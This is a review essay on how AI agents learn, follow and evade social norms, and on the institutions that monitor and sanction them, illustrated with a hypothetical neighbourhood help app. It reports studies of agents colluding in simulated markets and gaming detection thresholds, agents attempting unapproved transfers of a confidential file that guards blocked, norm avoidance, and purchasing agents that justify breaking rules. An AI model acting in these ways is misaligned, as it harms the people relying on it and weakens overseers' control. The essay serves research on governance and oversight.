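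In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learnt most of them within 300 steps, while trial-and-error methods need millions. On average, newcomers found 83% of the norms, but only 32% of the rules they inferred were real norms. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real norms, and others were mistakes. For example, newcomers concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning kept it from getting that dirty. The method also can't distinguish a norm that is hard to keep from one that doesn't exist. Newcomers were unsure about the real norm that farmers must pay cleaners, because farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

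An agent that obeys a norm also gives the next newcomer evidence that the norm exists. To test whether this makes norms last, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave agents limited lifespans and replaced each one with a novice when it died. A ban on eating too many apples lasted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river did not last reliably even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from.

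Norms also arose among three novice agents that started with none. Each assumed that the others already knew the norms, so when one tried out a rule that it thought might exist, the others took this as evidence for the rule, and the group converged. Many of the resulting norms served no purpose. Several new AI agents in uHelp could invent a Sunday rule in the same way, and people who noticed that Sundays had become quiet might start to follow it.

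### Learning from punishment

Agents can also learn norms from what a group punishes. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that can see a public record of punishments. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what another agent is doing. The agent gets a bonus for punishing when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty for punishing when it doesn't. The agent gets no bonus for obeying norms, but learns to obey them because being punished lowers its reward.

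In one game, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster when it fills more of the field, so agents gain by agreeing on one. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. With the classifier, one colour came to fill more than half the field on average, and the agents earned more in total, even counting what they lost through punishment. Sometimes that colour was blue, which none of them preferred. If agents happened early on to plant blue and punish those who didn't, the classifiers learnt this pattern and the group kept enforcing it.

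The method works best when punishments are public. In a second game, agents that learnt only from punishments they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents with the full record of punishments. An agent would have less to learn from in uHelp, because a bad rating changes only the rater's own trust.

The researchers also had to stop the classifier from learning partway through, because the early gains faded when they let it continue. This may be because agents had stopped the punished behaviour, so the classifier no longer received examples of it and stopped predicting the group's disapproval. But a classifier that has stopped learning can't pick up later changes in the norms.

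### Rules with no direct benefit

The Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, smoke the feathers of their arrows, although this doesn't seem to make the arrows work better. They mock the one man who makes his arrows differently. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield call such norms *silly rules* (*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, 2018). Keeping a silly rule brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, but it may mean a great deal to the group. An AI that learnt to make arrows by copying only the useful steps would break the Awá's norms.

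Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help members learn whether others will enforce the important ones. They simulated groups of 100 agents that meet in random pairs. In each meeting, one member is the potential victim of an outsider, who breaks a rule unless the other member punishes violations. If the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys it and loses 1 when he breaks it. If the rule is silly, she gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the other member punishes violations. Ignoring the cost of showing that one will punish, membership is worthwhile if more than half of the members punish violations. A member who expects to lose by staying can leave permanently.

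Suppose 60% of a group's members are punishers, but something has shaken everyone's confidence in that figure. Each member still estimates 60%, but only as firmly as if she had seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. If the next person she meets doesn't punish, her estimate falls to 1.2 ÷ 3 = 0.4, and she may leave a group that is good for her. Silly rules give her extra meetings in which she can learn while risking little. If she meets ten people and six punish, her estimate stays at 7.2 ÷ 12 = 0.6.

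The simulations supported this reasoning when members lost little by showing that they would punish. With nine silly meetings for every important one, about 75% of groups survived 250 rounds, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% of members were punishers, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. Silly rules did no good when members were already confident about the share of punishers. If members also lost a lot by showing that they would punish, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.

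The model assumes that a member who punishes violations of one rule punishes violations of all of them. In a real community, a neighbour who complains when someone doesn't greet him may do nothing when someone breaks a promise. His complaint would then be poor evidence that he enforces important norms.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. In the 2022 version, by Köster and colleagues, agents forage for berries, and one kind makes them ill after a delay. A taboo on that kind helps them avoid it because punishment comes sooner than the illness. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry improves the agents' overall returns further because it gives them more practice in enforcing rules. The researchers chose the taboos, so the agents didn't have to decide what to forbid.

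Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise that if an AI system can't keep every rule, it should give up silly ones first. They leave open whether a community would suffer if many AI agents ignored its silly rules. If Biel's agent leaves out the customary greeting, nobody is directly worse off, but neighbours lose one sign that members still take the group's rules seriously.

### A sense of what is appropriate

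In their 2024 paper on appropriateness, Leibo and colleagues theorize that people can follow norms without calculating the penalty for breaking them. A person in effect asks what someone like her does in a situation like this, and completes the pattern from experience. The answer depends on the setting, so a joke that is fine in a friend's kitchen may not be appropriate at a funeral. Sanctions keep these patterns in place, and much of the behavior they involve is arbitrary. People can state some norms as explicit rules but would struggle to put others into words.

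Language models also work by completing patterns, so on this theory they might behave appropriately given suitable examples and enough context. But an agent can reproduce a pattern without knowing which parts of it the community enforces.

### Testing language models on unfamiliar norms

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language-model agents can make this distinction. They placed a newcomer with two established agents that discuss difficult exam questions. The established agents follow a hidden norm, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble", and share their reasoning only with agents that follow it too. They reply "No response" to any agent that doesn't. The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms that the newcomer was unlikely to know from its training data. Seeing the others' reasoning improves the newcomer's answers, so it has a reason to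 learn the norm.

Newcomers with only a record of their last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norm. Their accuracy stayed below 30%, even when they used a version of Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a *normative module*, a separate step that edits the newcomer's answer to fit the norm. One version imitated the established agents' style, and another wrote down its best guess at the norm before editing the answer. The modules greatly improved norm-following, though the results varied with the kind of norm and the model. Some of the improvement may have come from the hint that norms exist and matter, which adding a module also gives the newcomer.

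In the next test, individual established agents also had quirks that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied these along with the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the module's description of the norm also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The models that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks, even with modules designed to pay attention to refusals.

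Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. To test whether the models would too, the researchers limited answers to 200 words and gave the established agents quirks that used many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomers did not become more selective about what they copied. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

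The test with the word limit is the stronger evidence, because without the limit a newcomer could copy everything and be fairly sure of including the norm. But all the norms concerned the form of written answers, and the newcomer was a small model, Gemma 3 4B. Models may do better with ordinary human norms because their training data discusses such norms, and uHelp's members would sometimes explain what had annoyed them. The results still raise a doubt about Feng and colleagues' finding that agents on Moltbook adopt local norms, because an agent that copies a community's habits will appear to know its norms as long as the habits and norms match.

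### Norms with exceptions

An agent also needs to know when a norm doesn't apply. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) proposes a system that handles this question separately from the agent's task. The agent, Pinocchio, learns its task by trial and error to collect rewards, while advisers representing stakeholders, such as users, manufacturers and the police, act as Jiminy Cricket. The advisers use arguments for and against applying each norm in the current situation. For a taxi, a passenger's medical emergency might override the ban on speeding, and an icy road might restore it. People can inspect these arguments, whereas norms learnt only through penalties would be harder to inspect. A second algorithm extracts the arguments from data, so designers don't have to write every exception themselves.

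Alcaraz also identifies a problem he calls *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games the norms. For example, if uHelp excused members who already had a job that day, Biel's agent could accept a two-minute errand every morning and decline everything else. It would break no norm, but Biel would do almost nothing for his neighbours. Alcaraz proposes ways to discourage this, but it is hard to prevent completely because Biel may sometimes have a genuine errand, and a record of jobs alone wouldn't show which errands were genuine.

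### Unjust norms

Suppose uHelp's members rarely help families from one housing block and stop choosing volunteers who do. An agent that infers norms from behaviour would learn to avoid those families. An agent that learns from sanctions would also learn to shun the volunteers who help them, and the next newcomer would take that agent's behaviour as further evidence of the norm. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that real norms may discriminate unfairly. Agents that are better at learning and keeping norms could therefore make an unjust community worse.

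One reply is that an agent can know a norm without obeying it. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, an agent's belief that a norm exists is separate from the penalty it assigns to breaking that norm, so a designer could set the penalty to zero for discriminatory norms. Biel's agent could then warn him that helping the excluded families may lose him some helpers, but still treat the families' requests like any others. This would be a *side constraint*, a limit that no local norm can override. The fixed requirements that Kazeev and Phan propose work similarly.

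A side constraint is harder to apply when the injustice isn't obvious. Members of uHelp might say they simply prefer to help people they know, and an agent might not recognise this as discrimination. *Normative alignment*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues more generally that prohibitions are often brittle in open-ended environments. It proposes anchoring agents in "thick" values such as a duty of care, which could help Biel's agent see that the families need help whatever the local custom is. The talk also calls for democratic governance, so that such agents don't impose their developers' idea of what is good for people.

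Members can also challenge an unjust norm, and an agent could help them by pointing out that requests from one block usually go unanswered. It is less clear whether AI agents should themselves try to change norms. When a listener asked Hadfield about this, she said that people should decide it through their institutions, and that aligning agents with those institutions doesn't require giving the agents a vote. Another listener worried that AI agents would let institutions drift away from what people want, because institutions have so far depended on people to run them. This concern is serious because unjust norms sometimes end when ordinary people refuse to enforce them, and that check would disappear if obedient AI agents did the enforcing.

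An agent could also break a norm when it has a good reason. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that agents should follow learnt rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and seek new agreements when the effort is worthwhile. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes that an agent approximate what the affected people would agree to, using rules as shortcuts. The families in the housing block would be unlikely to agree to a norm that excludes them, so by this standard Biel's agent should help them.

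Leaving such decisions to an agent's judgement is also risky. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that rules are predictable and easier to evaluate, but that following them rigidly can lead to poor outcomes. An agent that uses judgement can adapt to new situations, but it can also find excuses more easily, as many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Hadfield cites the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that people readily produce self-serving reasons and reason better when others can criticise them.

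An agent that departs from a norm should therefore do so openly and give its reasons to someone who can overrule it. Biel's agent could propose accepting a request from the excluded block, explain why, and let him decide. If it secretly ignored the norm of give and take because it judged the norm unjust, the other parents couldn't tell whether it was acting on principle or taking advantage of them.

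## What can institutions do that well-meaning agents cannot?

Biel can overrule his own agent but not Carla's. If her agent promises him a school run and cancels an hour before, he can only complain and trust her less. An institution can apply the same rule to both agents, whoever built them, and penalize whichever one breaks it.

### Preventing a violation or punishing it

An institution can uphold a norm in two ways. It can make the forbidden act impossible, which is called *regimentation*, or it can leave the act possible but detect and sanction it, which is called *enforcement*. uHelp already regiments the timing of ratings, and it weakly enforces the norm of turning up.

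Suppose the community wants to stop agents from volunteering for everything and withdrawing before the deadline. The app could regiment this by limiting each member to two open offers at a time. Nobody would have to watch for violations, but a member with a free Saturday couldn't offer to run three errands. The app could also remove the option to cancel, which would leave a volunteer who fell ill with no proper way to withdraw. *Governing Governance* (2017) raises the same problem with speed limits, which a driver may have good reason to break in an emergency.

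Regimentation also suits prohibitions better than duties, because software can block Biel's offer but can't make him walk to the school. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) adds that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible.

The app could instead enforce the norm by letting members cancel but suspending anyone who did so three times in a month without a good reason. Somebody would then have to judge the reasons and treat similar cases alike. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes a design that keeps the norms in one record and the history of sanction decisions and their outcomes in another.

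A sanction may also need another sanction to enforce it. In *Governing Governance*, a passenger without a train ticket must pay a fine, and a guard throws her off the train if she refuses. Online, the last step is usually regimentation, because software can close an account whether or not its owner agrees.

### Online institutions

An *electronic institution* implements both methods in software. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes it as a machine-readable specification of roles and norms, with a program that admits agents and applies sanctions. The institution's designers decide which messages each role may send at each stage, but not how an agent chooses among them.

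In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza describe a similar class of systems in which people and AI agents interact entirely online. Every action is a message that passes through the system's interface, so the system controls who enters and what each member can do at any moment. In uHelp, a volunteer may send an offer while a request is open, and the requester may accept it. Once Ana accepts Biel's offer, the system can record his commitment to fetch her son at five.

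The system works without information about whether Biel or his agent made the offer, or why. This helps a mixed community because members don't have to inspect one another's programs. But the record covers only what passes through the interface. If Biel tells Ana at the school gate that he can't come, the system will still show a commitment.

Noriega, Verhagen, Padget and d'Inverno have spent years studying how to build values into such institutions, an approach they call *conscientious design*. In *Design Heuristics for Ethical Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues offer eleven heuristics for this, which they describe as work in progress. Noriega et al. (2023) aimed for institutions that are provably aligned with some values. Noriega and Plaza ask only for an objective way to observe how far a system is aligned.

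### A worked case: city traffic

Noriega and Plaza's main example is a system that coordinates traffic in a city where people drive some vehicles and software drives others. The city commissions the system, a builder makes it, and residents, drivers and car manufacturers use it. They turn values into design requirements in five steps:

| Step | In the traffic system |
|---|---|
| Select values | The parties agree on labels such as safety, sustainability and fluid traffic |
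| Interpret them | They take safety to mean few accidents and violations, and list ways to achieve it |
| Make them observable | They name states that must never occur, such as deadlock, and indicators such as the number and type of accidents |
| Build in instruments | They add automatic gates to restricted zones and require self-driving cars to carry black boxes |
| Assess alignment | They check the results, compare the cost with that of ordinary traffic lights and police, and ask whether each party is satisfied |

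The city wants a system that is safe, inexpensive and popular, while manufacturers want one that is easy to comply with and favours self-driving cars. Even "safety" probably means different things to them. Noriega and Plaza therefore ask for consensus at every step and accept that the project may end if the parties can't agree on the values. They also judge the finished system by each party's own values, so a system could meet every agreed target and still fail by the residents' values.

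The example also shows the limits of the approach. A gate can prevent forbidden entry to a restricted zone, but a driver can still speed on an open street, and the city has to catch him. The model assumes that all activity is online, which fits the gate's decision better than the driving. Forbidding gridlock in a system's specification also doesn't guarantee that it will never happen. The example is an illustration, with no results from a working system.

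### Do outside rules work better than instructions?

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested an institution on language-model agents in a simulated market. Two firms sold two products, and each firm decided every round how much of each to produce. Agents in earlier markets of this kind had divided the products between them. The researchers compared firms under no rules, firms whose prompts banned collusion, and firms under an institution.

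The institution's public rulebook listed five standings for a firm: active, warned, fined, suspended and credited. Credited was a brief rehabilitation stage that could follow a fine. The rulebook also listed every permitted move between standings, including ways back to good standing. One program, which used no language model, looked for signs of collusion in the public market results, such as each firm concentrating on one product. Another applied the penalties and recorded them in a log that it could add to but not change. Fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit. A suspended firm produced nothing for several rounds, and a firm that went back to competing could earn credits to reduce its fines.

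The researchers ran 90 markets under each condition, using three models in six pairings. They scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Markets with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution reduced the average score in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall. The score for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the ban, but this could be chance, since each pairing had only 15 markets.

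Reminders as well as fines may have contributed to the improvement, because firms under the institution received a notice every round with their current standing and advice on how to recover, while the ban was a fixed text. The detector also used much the same measures as the collusion score, so firms could have learnt to look competitive on those measures without customers gaining much. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may game fixed thresholds. The lower profits don't settle whether customers gained much, because they partly reflect the fines.

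Firms also kept breaking the rules. The institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 markets. For a sanction to deter a firm that cares only about profit, the paper gives this condition:

p × S ≥ G

Here p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty during a monitoring period, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and G is the extra profit from one round of collusion. If collusion earns a shop 2 more per round and p is 0.25, the penalty must cost at least 8 to meet the condition. But if the monitoring period lasts four rounds, the shop can gain 8, so the penalty must cost at least 32 to deter collusion. The condition therefore guarantees deterrence only when the monitoring period is a single round.

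Written instructions worked much better in Abdullah X (2026), *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*. An agent working for one organisation held a confidential file and had to pass a task to a specialist. A specialist at another organisation offered the highest payoff, but the agent needed approval to send the file there. Some versions added a guard, a program outside the model that could block an action and let the agent try something else. Each version ran 384 times.

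| Rule | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 46 (12.0%) |
| Short instruction | 27 (7.0%) |
| Detailed instruction | 0 |
| Detailed instruction plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 (5.7%) |
| Guard that checks the original permission and any approval | 0 |

Agents never attempted a violation when given the detailed instruction. With the stronger guard, they attempted violations in 51 runs, and the guard blocked every attempt. In 44 of those runs, the agent then finished the task by a permitted route. The weaker guard failed because it depended on a permission record that ordinary changes to the file could alter. An institution that relies on such a record may do worse than a well-written instruction.

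The two studies' results probably differ because the agents gave up different amounts by obeying. An agent earned 9 for asking for approval to send the file and 10 for sending it without approval, and the detailed instruction explained what to do instead. In the market, the ban conflicted with the firms' goal in every round, and it was harder to tell where collusion began. The studies also used different models. Abdullah X notes that zero violations in 384 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, and that only one agent made the decisions in this test. A community that expects agents to gain a lot by breaking a rule has good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

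### Identity, records and exclusion

A sanction works only if it affects someone who minds it. Suppose uHelp suspends Biel's agent for cancelling too often, and he registers a copy under another name, which starts with a clean record. To prevent this, the app has to link every agent to a principal and count cancellations against that principal.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) calls for shared technical systems outside the agents, comparable to the protocols that make the web work. These systems would link actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm less mature. Ana would need such a remedy, because knowing that Biel's agent broke its promise doesn't reimburse her for the taxi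 her son took home. uHelp could hold a deposit from every principal whose agent makes promises and use it to reimburse her, but this would shut out members with no money to spare.

Agents from outside a community are harder to identify. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting distinctive markers where a suspect agent will read them, so that the company running the agent can search for the markers and trace the owner. Owners don't have to register in advance or reveal their identity all the time. Simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and more elaborate ones survived paraphrasing. The method depends on the company's willingness to search.

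Records can also show why an agent broke a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), purchasing agents that broke company rules under pressure openly justified doing so. An institution that kept these explanations could learn which rules agents treat as negotiable, as long as agents continued to explain themselves.

Exclusion may only move the problem elsewhere. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents could join a group that punished free riders or one that didn't. Reasoning models systematically chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated. If uHelp adopted strict rules, the worst agents might move to a more lenient neighbourhood.

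*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents trade with one another in *sandbox economies*, markets wholly or partly closed off from the human economy, with audits, reputations and oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a sandbox's degree of openness to the outside its *permeability*, and points out that a fully sealed sandbox would have little value. In uHelp, agents could arrange school-run swaps overnight that would become binding only when their principals confirmed them in the morning. This would catch many bad swaps if the principals read them before confirming.

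### What the law requires

The main statutes in the European Union and the United States contain few rules on how AI agents from different providers must treat one another. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the providers and deployers of each system. Under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies when Biel's agent writes to Ana, but not when it writes to her agent. The Act also requires automatic logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, but these duties do not yet apply. A neighbourhood help app would probably not count as high-risk.

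Under the US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court cannot reject a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as the agents' actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines when they are. But an unpaid promise to fetch a neighbour's child is rarely a contract, so uHelp's members would mostly have to rely on their own institution.

### Building values into the architecture

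An institution can also protect a value by controlling which agents receive information and which can make decisions. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (Pesare, Hose and colleagues, 2026) proposes one design each for privacy, pluralism and fairness.

The privacy design gives each kind of personal data to a separate agent. These agents never communicate with each other, and they replace exact details with broader categories before sending anything to a coordinator. If a patient asks about treatment for high blood pressure, the coordinator consults only the medical agent, but if he also asks what he can afford, it consults the financial agent too. Biel's calendar agent could tell uHelp that he is free on Saturday without mentioning Friday's clinic appointment. Pesare and colleagues argue that filtering only the final answer would be too late, because the details might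 already have influenced the agents' reasoning.

To support pluralism, agents with different viewpoints discuss a question with no coordinator. In the paper's example, they summarise news about a climate summit from nationalist, environmentalist and minority perspectives. The system measures how close they are to agreement and nudges them towards compromise if they get stuck. If they still disagree, the user sees the disagreement and decides.

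The fairness design makes an agent propose a plan before it acts. A reviewing agent then activates guards for the kinds of bias the plan might involve. In a hiring example, a guard flags a ranking that puts a man above a better-qualified woman, and a human recruiter chooses the woman.

Pesare and colleagues have not tested these designs, and their examples assume that each part works. A guard can miss a violation, as the file experiment showed. De Marzo and colleagues found that language-model agents tend to follow a majority, so the news agents might agree only because the minority agent gave in. The designs may also conflict. A guard against gender bias may need to know the applicants' gender, which the privacy design could withhold. Pesare and colleagues leave how to combine the designs to future research.

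### Capture and surveillance

The stronger an institution is, the more harm it can do if its owner misuses it. In Noriega and Plaza's scheme, the owner decides when to deploy, update or close the system, and may be a company that wants a large market share. If a company bought uHelp, it could show requests first to agents whose principals paid a fee, and members could not bypass the interface.

Public rules make this easier to detect. *Institutional AI* (2026), a companion to the market study with the same main title, notes that regulators could inspect such rules without seeing the agents' private code. But members who can read an unfair rule still need a way to change it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* cites work showing that software institutions can implement Ostrom's design principles, one of which is that people affected by rules can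 help change them. Edelman and colleagues argue for aligning institutions together with AI, and their argument applies here too, since a program that enforces an unfair rule perfectly makes the rule's effects worse.

Institutions also have to monitor their members. To excuse a volunteer who cancelled because of illness, uHelp would need information about his illness. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that privacy law and the lack of an authority that everyone trusts can limit central records when agents belong to different organisations. uHelp could reduce the intrusion by recording only that a member had a valid excuse. Someone would still have to check the excuse, and members would have to trust that person with the details.

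### Rules that sacrifice the weakest member

An institution can harm weak members even if nobody has captured it. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) studied games in which three agents with different resources had to contribute enough to reach a shared target. With the agents and task held fixed, changing the rule for what happened after a shortfall shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model.

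One rule eliminated the poorest agent after each failed round. In one version of the game, the agents held 1, 5 and 6 units and needed 10 in total. The two richer agents could reach the target without the poorest, but if nobody contributed in the first round, the poorest was eliminated. Across the seven models, this rule eliminated the poorest agent in 30% to 87% of games.

The wording of the rule mattered as well as its effect. In a single round with GPT-5.1, the elimination rate rose from 22% to 81% when the rule named the poorest agent as the one who would lose, although the payoffs were identical. Hiding who would lose helped only briefly in longer games, because the agents worked out the rule from who had already been eliminated. No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9% of agents lost on average, and the least safe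 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58% lost.

These are artificial games about survival, but uHelp could create a similar incentive by accident. Suppose it limited its membership whenever too many requests went unanswered, and removed whoever had helped least. The mother in cancer treatment would be removed first. Agents whose principals were safe could also let requests fail in order to shrink the group. The members could test for this problem by simulating the rule with the models they use.

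### Agents that act faster than people can check

*Virtual Agent Economies* warns that people will often be unable to oversee agents in real time, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and concludes that designers need to set limits beforehand. In the collusion experiment, even an automatic institution took until about the fifth round, on average, to impose its first sanction in the markets where it acted. If agents set quantities every second, those rounds would take about five seconds, too little time for a person to review the log.

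A guard that checks each action before it takes effect can keep up with the agents, but it catches only violations its designers knew how to describe. An institution can also slow the agents down. uHelp could hold all offers for two hours before showing them to Ana, so that neighbours who read their messages after work could compete with Biel's agent, which answers within a second. Ana would need a way to skip the wait when her son was already standing outside the school. Her agent would then have a reason to call every request urgent, so the app would also have to limit how often she could skip the wait.

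## What happens when values, norms and agents change?

Suppose uHelp adopts the two-hour wait so that neighbours can compete with fast AI agents for the chance to help. Three years later, many of those neighbours have moved away, and the newcomers mostly want someone reliable to fetch their children on time. The rule no longer suits the people who live under it, even though nobody has changed or broken it.

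### When values and norms disagree

Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, say that a mixed community is in *value-norm equilibrium* when its norms agree with its members' values, so that members can follow the norms and act on their values at the same time. They expect any equilibrium to be temporary, because members come and go, and technology and laws change. Some people also find out what matters to them only when they have to act on it, so a norm that everyone approved can later conflict with their values.

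The paper lists several kinds of disagreement, with examples from a pandemic:

| What disagrees | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and her own values | She gets vaccinated although her religious principles oppose it |
| A person's action and a norm | She doesn't wear a mask |
| A person's values and a norm | The law makes vaccination mandatory, and she objects to it |
| A person's values and the society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
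| A norm and the society's values | A vaccination requirement stays in force after the pandemic ends |
| A norm and what most people do | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

These cases need different remedies. The lung patient's colleagues may not be breaking any norm, so stricter enforcement wouldn't help her, though a new norm might. Stricter enforcement could make the passengers wear masks, but if they ignore the rule because the danger has passed, dropping the rule would be better.

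Ajmeri and colleagues think a community can work well near equilibrium, without perfect agreement, and that some disobedience may even be desirable. The uHelp volunteers who kept helping families from the shunned housing block are one example of such disobedience.

### Changing the norm or changing the members

A community can move back towards equilibrium in two ways. In *norm revision*, the organisation changes its norms, as uHelp would do if it shortened the wait. In *value reflection*, a member reconsiders how much her values matter to her, or becomes aware of one she already held. For example, a newcomer whose neighbour has fetched her son a few times might realise that she likes knowing the people who help her.

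If members never reflect, an organisation may have to keep changing its norms to suit passing wishes, or make them ever more rigid and complicated. People stop trusting norms that lag behind events, but if norms change every month, members can't rely on one another to know them.

Ajmeri and colleagues propose two thresholds, one at which members' values have shifted so far that the norms have to change, and another at which members have adopted a norm so thoroughly that their own values change. An organisation might reach the first when people stop following its rules because they have lost confidence that it can protect their security. Nobody has yet located either threshold for a mixed community. A single figure is unlikely, since even in the naming game the share of agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely between models.

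The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It proposes giving AI agents their own procedure for value reflection, in which an agent would consult its principal "when necessary", but it leaves open when that would be. If Biel's agent decided without asking him that he now cared more about speed than about his neighbours, it would be replacing his values with its own guess about them.

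### Why compliance is a poor measure

An organisation can easily count how often members keep a norm, but the count doesn't show whether they believe in the norm or fear the penalty for breaking it. For example, a woman who gets vaccinated despite her principles counts as a success, but if the authorities stopped checking, she might behave very differently from someone who wanted the vaccine.

Ajmeri and colleagues suggest watching for other signs, such as repeated deviations from a norm, open challenges to it, and falling trust in the organisation. They would also record whether people find enforcement fair and how burdensome it is. Members could test a norm by deliberately breaking it in a low-risk way that serves a value, and explaining why. For example, Carla might answer an urgent request before the two hours are up and tell the group that a child was waiting in the rain.

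These signs can also mislead. People who fear an organisation may not complain, and a member with a selfish motive can invent a good reason for breaking a norm. AI agents could produce hundreds of challenges overnight, so uHelp would have to count the principals behind them. Habit can also hide problems. *SPEAR* (2026), which proposes principles for how people and AI agents should interact, notes that repeatedly accepting a system's default reinforces it without showing that it is still appropriate.

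Some researchers have studied how to revise norms while a system is running. Ajmeri and colleagues cite Dell'Anna and colleagues on revising sanctions (2020) and on using data to revise conditional norms (2022), and Morris-Martin and colleagues on letting agents direct the creation of norms (2023). But Ajmeri and colleagues say that such methods often respond only to compliance or effectiveness and ignore whether the norms still fit people's values.

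Judging norms by compliance alone can lead to bad revisions. Suppose uHelp's volunteers make 100 offers a month and cancel 20, so compliance is 80%. A program then raises the penalty for cancelling. Cautious members stop volunteering, and the rest make 40 offers and cancel only two. Compliance rises to 95%, but neighbours now complete 38 jobs a month instead of 80.

### Real change and noise

One changed answer doesn't show that a person's values have changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

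On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent on comparisons they found harder. For some participants, a model fitted to their choices relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Other participants' answers seemed to vary at random. Models had error rates 5% to 16% higher when predicting the answers of unstable participants than those of stable ones.

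An AI system should adapt when people change their answers because they have reconsidered, but not when they are just tired. Repeating questions helps to distinguish the two, because an answer that flips back and forth within an hour is probably noise. A lasting change is harder to interpret. A participant who starts to consider only life expectancy may have decided that nothing else is relevant, or may want to finish the survey sooner. Keswani and colleagues point out that data on choices alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

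People also act against a value without giving it up. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during a negotiation because her manager tells her to. An assistant that observed her only during the negotiation might conclude that she no longer cared about honesty, when the context had only made it less important for a while.

### Agents and people who adapt to each other

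So far, the agent has only had to adapt to changes in people. In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) argue that the agent's own actions also change what people expect of it and how much they trust it, so it should take these effects into account. For instance, a robot that has startled someone might slow down to regain their trust.

Their model divides the situation into a task state *e*, which the agent can observe, and a person's internal state *p*, such as her trust and expectations, which it can't. It estimates *p* from cues such as her face, posture or comments, and uses Bayes' theorem to update the estimate. Each action *a* can change both states. The agent's reward has two parts:

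reward = ⟨progress on the task (e, a), the person's satisfaction (e, p, a)⟩

This setup is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The designer has to choose how to weigh the two rewards against each other, because there is no formula for doing so.

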